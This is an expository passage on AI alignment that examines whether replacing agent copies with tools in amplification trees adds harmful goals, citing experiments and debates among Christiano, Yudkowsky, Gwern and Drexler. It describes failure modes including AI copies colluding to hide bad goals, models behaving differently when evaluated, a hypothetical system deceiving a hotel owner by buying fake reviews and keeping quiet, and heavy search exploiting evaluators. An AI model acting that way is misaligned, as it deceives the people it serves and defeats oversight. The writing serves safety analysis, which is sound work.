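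Ought's *Amplification Revisited* combines this menu with the recursive tree, in what the primer calls generalized amplification. A node can answer at once, ask a subquestion, run a search, execute a Python program, write out its reasoning or check an answer. It asks its subquestions one after another, so the answer to one can determine the next. To compare the logarithms of the populations of the United States and China, a node would look up the two populations and compute the logarithms, without needing any copies of itself. A node with a vaguer question could still ask copies of itself for help, and they would have the same menu.

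Ought left the implementation as an exercise for the reader. It described the exercise as a small change to a method for choosing several actions in a row, but the chapter on that method was also unfinished. So the primer shows what a mixed tree would look like, but Ought didn't measure whether one works better than a tree of copies or a single node with tools. Later experiments come closer to measuring this.

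### A million moves without an error

One of these experiments dealt with errors without tools. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models failed completely at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle once it had enough disks. They failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt contained the full algorithm. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models succeeded at a high rate with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

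Meyerson and colleagues solved the twenty-disk version with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, by having each call produce a single move. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system sends the same prompt several times and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It discards responses that are too long or badly formatted, since these tend to come from faulty reasoning. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

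The arithmetic shows why this works. Let p be the probability that one call is right, and let k be the lead an answer needs. If all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a million steps. The tree of 1,000 nodes that was right 0.004% of the time would be right 99.9% of the time, using roughly 3,060 calls instead of 1,000. Voting thus raises the tree's success rate far more than handing half its calls to tools. A million-step task at the same error rate would succeed only about a third of the time with a lead of three, but about 99% of the time with a lead of four. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

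All this depends on the calls making different mistakes, which they mostly did here. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, gpt-4.1-mini got no step wrong in both. But in the full run some steps had much higher error rates than others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The problem is worse with copies of one person. If that person believes that 7 × 8 is 54, every copy will vote for 54. A calculator is then more useful than another hundred copies because it doesn't share the person's mistakes.

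A program of a few lines can solve the puzzle much more easily by calling itself. To move a stack of n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. It can print all the moves for twenty disks within seconds, whereas Meyerson and colleagues' system needed at least three model calls per move, or more than three million in total. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, asked for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Printing the solution directly would mean listing 32,767 moves. The comment describes its testing as preliminary, and the program is in many textbooks, so the result is better evidence of the value of an interpreter than of the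 models' ability to find new algorithms.

Meyerson and colleagues accept that code solves the puzzle. They chose the puzzle because they could check every move, and they excluded tools to test whether models can carry out a very long task. The result matters most for long tasks that nobody can reduce to a program, such as deciding whether each of a million letters contains a complaint. Somebody still has to find steps small enough that the right answer is the most likely one. In this experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy in the prompt. They also tried a version that splits up tasks by itself and report promising results on multiplying large numbers, which a calculator can also do.

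### A model that calls itself from a code environment

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that combines copies of a model with an interpreter. The system stores a long prompt as a variable in a Python environment and gives the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model writes code that can look at parts of the prompt, call a model on any part, and store the results in further variables. When the code sets a variable named Final, the system returns that variable's contents as the answer.

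The variable works like one of Ought's pointers, since it lets the top node handle a text that it couldn't read in full. The interpreter also lets a node create other nodes in bulk. A person in HCH has to write out every subquestion, but a model with a loop can send one for each of 10,000 lines, or one for each pair of lines, about 50 million in total. Zhang and colleagues list runaway costs from such calls among the method's risks.

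The experiments separate the effect of the tool from that of the copies fairly well, because in one version the model has the code environment but can't call other models. GPT-5 is always the top node, and it mostly calls the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the called models aren't strictly copies of the agent. Scores are out of 100.

| Set-up | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
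| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code environment, no calls to models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The questions in CodeQA are about large collections of code, and those in BrowseComp-Plus have answers that lie in a few of 1,000 documents. The tool accounts for nearly all the improvement on both. GPT-5 alone scores zero on BrowseComp-Plus, but this isn't very informative because the documents total at least 6 million tokens and the model can take in only 272,000 at once.

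OOLONG is different because the model has to classify almost every line by its meaning and then count. The code environment alone lowered GPT-5's score from 44 to 36. Zhang and colleagues observed that models without sub-calls fell back on searching for keywords in such tasks. Python can count labelled lines perfectly, but it needs calls to a model to read and label each line. On OOLONG-Pairs, which requires comparing nearly every pair of entries, both the tool and the calls improved the score. OOLONG has only 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so the difference between 56 and 58 on OOLONG is a single task.

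More levels don't always help. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, the CodeQA score fell from 66 with no calls to 44 with three levels. That model often wrote code with syntax errors, and the nodes below it made the same errors when they also wrote code. One would expect this from a tree whose nodes fail often and in similar ways.

On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% with the code environment and one level of calls. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints on how to split up the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. So the same tool and the same copies gave very different results depending on how well the top node divided the work.

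### The same model with and without tools

Other recent experiments test a single model, rather than a tree, with and without tools. The gains are largest where the model lacks information. *AgentHop* (2026) tests questions that require following references from one scientific paper to another. GPT-5.3 codex answered 48.6% correctly from memory. It reached 79.3% when it could open papers and follow their references, and 82.5% when it could also search by keyword. Two other models gained 38 and 33 percentage points from the full set of tools.

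It is harder to show that the information itself caused such a gain, because tools might also help in other ways, such as by making a model work in smaller steps. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) tested this in an experiment with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Models had to find the relevant places in a body of code, either with plain text search or with extra tools that report how the code is organised. In a control condition, the same extra tools returned different content. Accuracy there stayed within about 0.01 of plain text search, so just having the tools made almost no difference.

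With the real content, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 0.114 to 0.214, and one with 32 billion improved from 0.289 to 0.314. The smaller model with tools still did worse than the larger model without them, so good information made up for only part of the difference between the nodes.

A tool can also help one model a lot and another not at all. On the image-based tasks in *AgentVista* (2026), search raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18.2% to 26.3% but left Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 13.4%. Tools for manipulating images raised Claude's score by about four points and Gemini's by about two. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for image-reading models trained to call tools over a comparable model trained without them. Many of the calls only confirmed what the model had already worked out.

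The calculation at the start of this section assumed that a tool only removes errors. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which gives models access to a geochemistry simulator, shows that a tool can also add them. Stronger models did better overall with the simulator and a weaker one did worse, but even the models that improved got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. On questions where the simulator's output was short, GPT-5.2 lost half of its earlier correct answers, compared with 9.1% for a Claude Sonnet model. If a node sometimes loses a correct answer because of how it uses its calculator, its error rate is no longer the 1% it had before.

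Tools can make a model's reasoning worse even when they improve its final answers. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that a code interpreter raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but made the models' written reasoning shallower. The models tended to consider only what the interpreter could compute, and their reasoning was less coherent the more often they called it. For example, a model might check a claim on many numbers without giving an argument that covers every case. In a tree, the parent node would receive correct answers more often, but would have less of an argument to examine when an answer was wrong.

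## The argument that a tool adds no new goal

The safety case for using tools in a tree concerns whether a tool could introduce an aim that the tree did not already have. Tools can also make a tree far more capable and introduce errors, but the case does not address those effects. No single author sets out the case in full, so the following version is a reconstruction from several authors, some of whom might not accept every step.

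1. Harmful aims come from optimisation pressure, meaning selection among many candidates by a score, and not from putting parts together as such.
2. A tool does not choose its output for the sake of later effects.
3. Joining nodes and tools creates no new optimisation pressure.
4. What tools return carries nobody else's aims into the tree.
5. Training the next model on the tool-using tree preserves all of this.

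Therefore, replacing an agent copy with a tool adds no goal to the composite system or to the model trained on it.

The conclusion only compares a tree that has the tool with one that has the copy. It can be true even if the tree is dangerous for other reasons, such as being made up of saboteurs, who would still be dangerous with a calculator as their tool.

The last three premises could fail even if every tool worked as intended. Well-meaning nodes might combine into a system that pursues a goal none of them has, a web page might contain instructions to whoever reads it, or training might reward the next model for something other than good answers. The first two premises are more basic because they concern where goals come from and why a tool would lack one.

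### Does putting parts together create an aim?

The first premise comes from Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had objected that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. If good people each carry out one step of a Turing machine's program, and none of them can see what the program is for, their goodness has no effect on what the program does.

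Christiano answered that he was not relying on aligned parts always making an aligned whole. He thought misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures inside a system, not simply from assembling it. A builder therefore has to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that improves their capability without introducing any, and repeat the process. He agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do.

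Yudkowsky and Christiano agree more on this premise than their exchange suggests. The danger in Yudkowsky's example comes from the program, which would do the same thing on any hardware. Nobody would worry if the people used the same method to add up columns of figures. The two disagree about whether a tree can become very capable without running a dangerous program. Christiano traced this to a disagreement about how far people can break thinking into separate parts, which he wanted to settle with experiments on simple tasks.

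The example also gives the clearest case of a harmless substitution. A tree can have a copy carry out each step of a program, or it can give the program to a code interpreter. Using the interpreter doesn't change any goals the program might have.

There is good evidence that optimisation pressure can produce unwanted aims. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning as a search through possible policies for one that expects the most reward. They give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. It received a reward only for collecting the coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. The reward was specified correctly, but the agent had learned to pursue something that only coincided with it during training.

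This doesn't show that pressure is the only source of harmful aims. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues traced unintended agency both to training that rewards outputs for their effects on people and to training on human writing, which plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Such a model would have copied the drive from people, rather than acquiring it because training favoured models that survived.

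The first premise is therefore too narrow. A better version is that harmful aims come from optimisation pressure or from imitating something that already has them. The difference matters for HCH because every copy in the tree imitates a person. It could also matter a great deal for a language model used as a tool, though not for a calculator, which imitates nobody.

Optimisation pressure doesn't always lead to harmful aims, either. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer if its task has limits in space, time and scope and its score penalises resource use and side effects. Abilities that don't help with the task still use resources, so optimisation tends to remove them. He compares this to a race car, which can't carry a load of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation system won't be able to plan a vehicle's route.

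How far this helps depends on what the score can detect. Yudkowsky imagined asking for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and getting one that also uses the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals. Testing it on cubes would not reveal the problem. A score that also counted running time would penalise the extra work, but only if the work took long enough to measure. Christiano agreed that optimising for one thing is liable to produce a system that optimises for another, and hoped to catch such cases by having a more capable overseer inspect how the weaker system works.

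He did not claim to know which kinds of optimisation are problematic, and builders have no reliable way to recognise them, though they know roughly what to look for. In an essay on making groups of copies harder to manipulate, he said that the people in the tree would have to understand what kind of optimisation makes a system incorrigible and avoid starting it, and that just being sensible would not be enough. He thought an existing person might manage this if they were paranoid, but his optimism depended mainly on future theoretical progress.

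### Google Maps and the pull towards agency

If a tool is defined as a component whose output is not selected for its later effects, the second premise must be true. It remains open whether the components people want to use fit this definition, and whether they will still fit it after a few rounds of improvement.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the optimistic case for tools in the early 2010s. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no goal that tricking the driver into accepting a route would serve.

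In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. The tool then displays the calculation, while the agent carries out A. Programmers can choose to build the tool as long as they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this separation.

The essayist Gwern quotes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and gives two reasons why people will not stop at building tools. The first is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed, so firms will want to remove the person. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they mostly picked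 among its suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also mentions that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. The new training favors recommendations that lead to higher reward, which is the kind of change that would turn a tool into an agent without changing how anyone invokes it.

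The second reason is that a system answers questions better when it chooses what to look at, how long to compute and which data to collect. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 a material fails. Testing every degree takes about 1,000 tests. Testing the middle of the range and using each result to decide which half to search next takes about ten. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the required precision rather than proportionally.

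Gwern gives many examples from machine learning. Networks do better when they can concentrate on the important parts of an input and spend longer on hard cases. A network that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would learn more if it could select more cat photos. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, began by predicting the moves in records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

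However, Gwern uses "action" in a much broader sense than the second premise requires. A translation network gives most weight to one word in a sentence because training rewarded accurate translations. A trainer can judge the translation without knowing what anyone later did with it, so the network can still be a tool. The same is true of a network that spends longer on a difficult sentence. The engineer's method of halving the range is a fixed rule that fits in a few lines of code. A tool can therefore have many of the gains on Gwern's list.

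Other gains are harder to get without giving up the premise. A network that requests a particular photo chooses its request for a later effect, which is what it will learn from the answer. This effect is small and easy to control if the network can choose only from a fixed set of photos, but a network that can search the internet can influence far more. Gwern's list also includes networks that learn from users whether a result was useful. These clearly fail the test, since training selects their outputs by how people react.

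### Keeping a tool fixed

A builder can decline these improvements by freezing the tool, leaving the choices to the nodes and accepting worse performance. In a tree, the person at a node already decides what to search for, which page to open and when to stop, so the tool doesn't need to. Leaving these decisions to people is slower, though. If a search involves ten decisions about which document to open, and each uses the full 15 minutes of one of Ought's workers, the search takes two and a half hours. A program that made those decisions might finish in seconds.

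Yudkowsky asked Christiano how much slower than its competitors his scheme could be and still succeed. Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom it. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, but expects their advantage to grow as tasks become harder and more valuable. A careful builder can keep the second premise true of their own tools but can't make competitors do the same.

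Drexler suggests reducing this drawback by separating learning from use. A self-driving car's manufacturer, for example, can collect data from the whole fleet, train new software centrally and test it before release, so individual cars don't have to learn from their own experience on the road. A search engine in a tree could work the same way. Each version would stay fixed, including any known errors, until the next one was ready.

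Freezing each version is not enough by itself. Suppose the developers release a new version every month and always keep the one that people used for longest. No version learns anything while in use, but the series of versions is selected for keeping people's attention. The developers also have to restrict what they consider when choosing which version to keep.

The way a tool presents its results raises the same problem. Karnofsky's tool summarises its calculation for the user, and a summary has to leave things out. Gwern reports a warning from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, that the summary might omit an important drawback or describe a plan in the most attractive way. Developers would encourage this if they tuned the summaries to get more plans accepted. Drexler would instead score advice by the results it would have if someone followed it, not by whether anyone does. For a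 route planner, this means scoring a route by how long it takes the drivers who use it, with no credit for attracting more drivers.

### Many services and no single agent

Drexler argues that a highly capable system need not end up as a single agent, although Gwern's claim that agents will outperform tools might suggest that it would. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a collection of systems that each perform particular tasks, such as translating a text, designing a component or predicting how people would judge an outcome. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can keep expanding. Together, these systems could do everything people expect from a general artificial intelligence.

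Drexler thinks that separate components would often also work better. A driving system that learned only on roads would rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds. It would do better with access to a model of human behaviour that had learned from many settings. Similarly, a theoretical physics system could call on a strong mathematics system, much as a node calls a tool, instead of rediscovering the mathematics itself.

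He also explains how a component can be intelligent without having plans of its own. A translator takes in one string of text and returns another. Other fixed functions predict the likely next situation from the current one, or estimate whether people would approve of an outcome. More knowledge and better reasoning improve all of these functions, but none of them has to pursue anything after the call ends. A self-driving car could use a superhumanly good predictor of human approval to help it steer and still go where its passenger told it to.

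Another advantage of fixed functions over agent copies is that they can't negotiate with each other. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that collusion may arise particularly easily between instances of the same AI, because they are likely to share goals. The copies in an HCH tree are instances of the same agent by design. Christiano wants them to cooperate, so their shared goals are an advantage as long as the goals are good. If the goals are bad, every copy has a reason to help the others hide that, but a lookup table can't collude with them.

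Drexler argues that a system made of capable agents need not itself behave as one agent. There is no standard way to add up the preferences of several agents, and a group of rational agents need not maximise anything. They may even compete, with one proposing plans and another looking for flaws. But he says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. People could deliberately build an agent from services, and he regards unintended agent-like behaviour as a real concern, pointing out that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler systems.

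Drexler's position therefore supports only part of the argument about tools. It gives reasons to think that a tree could be very capable without being a single agent, but we would still have to examine how a particular tree was put together. When he returned to the report four years later, he also accepted that language models had weakened some of it. He had argued that fitting general abilities into one system would be complicated and bring little benefit, but language models had shown how a single system could have very broad abilities. He added that such a model could easily act out a dangerous character if prompted to, even though it had no goals of its own.

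### One bad day in a million

Even if the first two premises hold, whether replacing a copy with a tool makes a tree safer depends on what the copy would have done. Christiano imagined a tree made of copies of himself and supposed, as an illustration, that on one day in a million he might have an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. That figure allows a rough comparison.

A tree that uses 10 million node-days of work would have 10 such failures on average. If tools do 90% of the work, 1 million node-days remain and the expected number falls to 1. This assumes that tools have no such urges and that the remaining work is no more likely to provoke them. The chance of at least one failure is still about 63%. To bring it below 1%, tools would have to do about 99.9% of the work.

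Using more copies would reduce failures, provided that their bad days are independent. If three copies do each day's work and the tree uses the majority's answer, a failure requires at least two of them to go wrong on the same task. The probability of that is about three in a trillion. Over 10 million tasks, the expected number of failures is 0.00003, though the work takes 30 million node-days. Christiano hoped for something similar when he proposed combining copies into a group that would fail only once in a billion days.

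Voting among copies does not help if something makes them fail together. Christiano's example is a clever argument that persuades a copy to sabotage the project. If ten copies saw the same argument, it would persuade all ten. No argument can persuade a calculator, so tools are most useful against failures that voting can't prevent.

Tools can also cause the same error in many parts of the tree. Suppose tools take over 9 million tasks with one call each, and a mistake in a unit-conversion table affects one call in a thousand. The tree then receives 9,000 wrong answers. Repeating a call doesn't help, because the table returns the same wrong number every time. Two people who worked out the conversion separately might disagree and notice that something was wrong.

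A faulty table is usually less dangerous than a copy with a harmful aim, for two reasons. The table gives wrong answers wherever its mistake happens to matter, whereas the copy can wait for the task where a wrong answer would do the most damage, and then cover it up. A tool is also easier to test. Drexler points out that developers can test a component separately without worrying that it has an incentive to deceive them. Once they correct the table, every node gets the right number. A copy with a harmful aim might behave well until the test is over, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

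### What a copy can refuse

Replacing copies with tools also removes a safeguard from the tree. A copy of a decent person can notice that a request looks harmful, ask what it is for and refuse to help. A code interpreter doesn't check whether a program is harmful, so it will run one that steals passwords as it would any other.

Suppose a harmful project requires 100 subtasks, each done by a different copy with a 5% chance of noticing that something is wrong. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. If tools take over 90 of the subtasks, the chance that one of the ten remaining copies notices is 40%. Replacing copies with tools can therefore remove nine tenths of the copies' bad days but also most of the protection against a bad request.

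These figures probably exaggerate the loss. Copies of the same person tend to miss the same things, and for many subtasks they can't tell what the answer is for. Someone multiplying 300 by 5,019 doesn't know whether the result will go into a tax return or a bomb design. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the people running the Turing machine. Even if they could write a different symbol whenever they wanted, they couldn't use this freedom well, because none of them understands what the whole computation is doing.

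The loss depends on which calls go to tools. It is close to zero for arithmetic and simple lookups. It is much greater when a tool replaces a node that would have read a whole plan before writing a program to carry it out, because that node might have noticed that the plan was to break into a hospital's computers. Such nodes also use a lot of resources, so designers are strongly tempted to automate their work.

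A corrigible copy might not refuse a harmful plan anyway, because Christiano's idea of corrigibility includes following instructions. It would warn the person in charge that the plan looked harmful, but might carry it out if they insisted. The warning would help if the person had overlooked the danger, but not if they wanted the harm. Replacing the copy with a tool therefore mostly increases the risk from mistakes at the top of the tree.

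Builders can restore some of this protection by adding a check to the tool. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, a Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The Guardrail compares the two using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by more than a threshold α, the system returns no prediction. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, releasing the answer makes the odds about ten times higher. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so the system withholds the answer if α is 2 and releases it if α is 3.

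This check allows for refusal without giving the tool a goal, but people have to decide which harms to check for and where to set α. A copy might object to something nobody thought to list. All nodes also share the check, so if it underestimates some kind of harm, it does so for every node. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

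*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one safeguard that complements safety measures for the whole system. In its example, an agentic program proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences of such actions. It can do this because the proposal describes an action with consequences, whereas the digits in a multiplication would give a check nothing to assess. In a tree, the check would have to happen just before a program runs or an email is sent, and it would need access to the question the tree is meant to answer.

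## When harmful aims arise from the way parts are joined

The third premise is that joining nodes and tools creates no new optimisation pressure. Checking the nodes and tools one at a time can't establish this, because a whole can have properties that none of its parts have. Yudkowsky (2018) made this point in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling slips of paper, and the room as a whole carries on a conversation in Chinese. Searle argued that nothing there understands Chinese, since the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But then the man can't use the room to order his favourite dish, because the rules determine what the room writes, whatever his tastes are.

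Christiano described his tree to Yudkowsky as people who live for a single day and pass messages using something like phone numbers, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He thinks an agent's good intentions apply only to what that agent understands, so if the bureaucracy understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions don't apply to it.

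### A bureaucracy in which nobody knows calculus

His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. The slope of the error gives the direction for the next step, and the way the slope changes helps to set the length. For a network with a million weights, a full table of those changes (the Hessian matrix) has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never writes the table down. To find how the slope g changes in a direction v, one can calculate it at the current weights w and again a small distance ε further on, and take

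(g(w + εv) − g(w)) / ε.

Suppose every agent in the tree starts out knowing only arithmetic, is bright enough to grasp algebra by evening, and then disappears. Yudkowsky asked how a tree of such agents could invent this method without simply operating a machine whose program they don't understand. He chose the example because no everyday metaphor seems to capture it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that anyone could do engineering with that picture, or would think of it without already knowing calculus. He also understood that the agents in a realistic version would be less able than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for a day would ever invent the wheel.

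So either the tree never reaches Hessian-free optimisation, which makes it weak, or it gets there by running an algorithm that no member understands. In the second case, the algorithm's aims matter rather than the members' decency. A code interpreter makes the second case much easier to reach, since an agent who doesn't know what a slope is can still run the formula above.

Christiano thought that people could divide up anything they can write down formally. One person can hold condition A and another condition B, while a third works with "the theory that satisfies A and B" without having read either condition. On this view, intuition is mostly a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps would also reach, and amplification should do well in such cases. He accepted that this brings back a version of Yudkowsky's worry. If people manipulate a theory mechanically because its predictions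 are correct, they need some way to tell whether it only makes predictions or also pursues a goal.

### How finely can people divide a problem?

Christiano had conceded that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation together, so his case depends on how far people can decompose cognitive work without producing such optimisation. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader tried to find where decomposition would fail, using the task of working out how to upload a human brain. The reader assumed that a competent scientist would need at least a year. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists could match that scientist by thinking for a week each, one after another. He thought different people could consider different approaches, check separate constraints and test a model against different observations, even if none of this splits perfectly. The reader agreed, since a week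 is long enough to learn what the others have found and still add something. But the reader doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week, although together they would have nearly 10,000 times as much thinking time. Nobody can absorb decades of other people's work in ten minutes, so the knowledge would have to be in the pattern of messages between these "human transistors", and the machine they formed would do the thinking.

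Christiano replied that the group would have to divide the knowledge as well as the work, as with conditions A and B. He asked what one person with all that knowledge could do that such a group could not.

He expected demonstrations to settle the matter. He thought that within one or two years there would be good evidence that people with moderate training could learn to break down tasks like Hessian-free optimisation without acting as transistors. When another reader asked about the demonstrations two years later, they had not appeared. Work on easier questions, including some physics problems, was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than he had hoped.

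Meyerson and colleagues later ran a much longer decomposition, the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi, but it gives little support to Christiano's side. Each model call made one move according to a strategy in the prompt, which is close to what the reader meant by a transistor. The run was harmless because the strategy was harmless and the people who wrote it understood it, whereas the tree in Yudkowsky's example must also find the strategy.

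### Two ways an honest group can go wrong

One commenter accused Christiano of wilful blindness for claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment. Christiano replied that removing it was his goal, and that he had never claimed to have done it. The third premise is therefore something a builder has to make true of each tree. Christiano also listed pressures that could prevent this: the people in the tree may optimise deliberately to keep up with competitors, selection may act on ideas as they pass from node to node, and a person may occasionally start pursuing a harmful aim.

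Elsewhere he described two routes by which a group can stop being corrigible even though every member is. The first is selection among patterns that spread through the group. Suppose nodes pass advice down to the copies they consult. They include a useful tip about long division in one subquestion on average, so the number of nodes holding it stays the same from level to level. Another tip ends with a request to repeat it to everyone, and nodes include it in two subquestions, so the number holding it doubles at each level. After twenty levels, 1,048,576 nodes hold the second tip for each one that holds the first. The second tip spreads whether or not it is useful, and no node has to prefer it to the first. Over enough levels, patterns that are better at getting repeated will crowd out the rest, and Christiano feared that some could become powerful agents in their own right.

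A calculator plays no part in this because it cannot store a pattern, but a shared cache can store one. If the cache keeps one node's way of splitting up a question, every later node with the same question gets the same split. A cache that listed the most reused answers first would work much like the program that shows whichever headline gets more clicks. Christiano thought this problem could probably be solved by taking the methods he proposed for making individuals more reliable and harder to manipulate and applying them to whole groups. He also called the problem complicated and confusing, and said the tools for analysing it were missing.

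The second route needs only two questions. A node asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question sounds like one a helpful assistant should ask, but together they make the tree maximise whatever the first answer contained.

A hotel owner, for example, might want better reviews without spending much. An honest node expresses this goal as a score equal to ten times the average rating out of five, minus the cost in thousands of pounds. New mattresses would bring the rating to 4.5 and cost £9,000, which scores 36. Training the staff would bring it to 4.3 for £4,000, which scores 39. Buying fake reviews would bring it to 4.9 for £1,000, which scores 48.

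Suppose there is a one-half chance that the owner, if told about the fake reviews, would forbid them, and the hotel would then train its staff instead. Telling the owner first has an expected score of 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 39 = 43.5, while saying nothing scores 48. If a program has generated every combination of plan and reporting date, the highest-scoring one is to buy the reviews and keep quiet.

A simple solver can find that answer. It returns the position of the largest number in a list, and its output for a given list is the same whatever happens to the hotel, so by the test for tools it has no goal. One node summarised the owner's wishes in one line and another listed all the options for completeness. Together they put the aim of deceiving the owner into the call, though neither did anything that looks wrong on its own.

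A copy of a decent person in the solver's place might have objected to the words "fake reviews". But if the nodes had hidden the descriptions behind pointers and passed on only the scores, the copy would have chosen the same plan. The failure therefore comes from how the answers are combined, and using the solver instead of the copy makes it only somewhat more likely. A better method would show the owner the leading plans before anyone acts, but this takes the owner's time and requires someone to have noticed that two ordinary questions could be dangerous together.

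### A billion candidates and one evaluator

The hotel example had only a handful of options, so a person could have read them all. A search tool can try far more options than anyone could read, so a tree that uses one depends on its evaluator, the node or group of nodes that judges which candidate answer is good.

Suppose one candidate in 100 million fools the evaluator into giving it the top score for a reason unrelated to its quality. If a search draws n candidates independently, the chance of drawing at least one such candidate is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ.

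| Candidates tried | Bits of selection | Expected number that fool the evaluator | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100 million | 27 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 30 | 10 | 99.995% |

The search tool is the same in all three rows. It draws candidates, gets their scores and returns the highest-scoring one. A node that tries 10,000 candidates will almost certainly get an honest answer, while a node that tries a billion will almost certainly get one that exploits the evaluator. No component acquires a goal between the first row and the last. Only the amount of selection changes, which in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates.

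A tree can keep its search tool and become much safer if the search stops at the first candidate that the evaluator rates as good enough. Suppose one candidate in a million is a really good answer and one in 100 million is an impostor. The search will stop after about a million tries, and the chance that it stops at an impostor is 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸), or about 1%. A search for the highest-rated of a billion candidates returns an impostor nearly every time. Stopping early works only while good answers are more common than impostors.

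For a 1% risk in the billion-candidate search, the evaluator could be fooled by no more than one candidate in 100 billion. Christiano made a rough estimate of what testing could show about people. A tester who writes a query every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten testers produce two million. He guessed that testers looking for trouble would find manipulative queries between ten and 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a year's work by ten testers would be equivalent to 20 million to two billion random queries. He felt fairly safe relying on a careful person to withstand 10⁸ random queries and fairly unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where between those numbers problems would start.

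Those figures are for a person answering questions, but an evaluator faces the same difficulty. If it fails on one in 100 million candidates, a test of 100 million random candidates will find no failures 37% of the time. Testers would need to try about 300 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In an afternoon, a search can easily examine more candidates than the test did.

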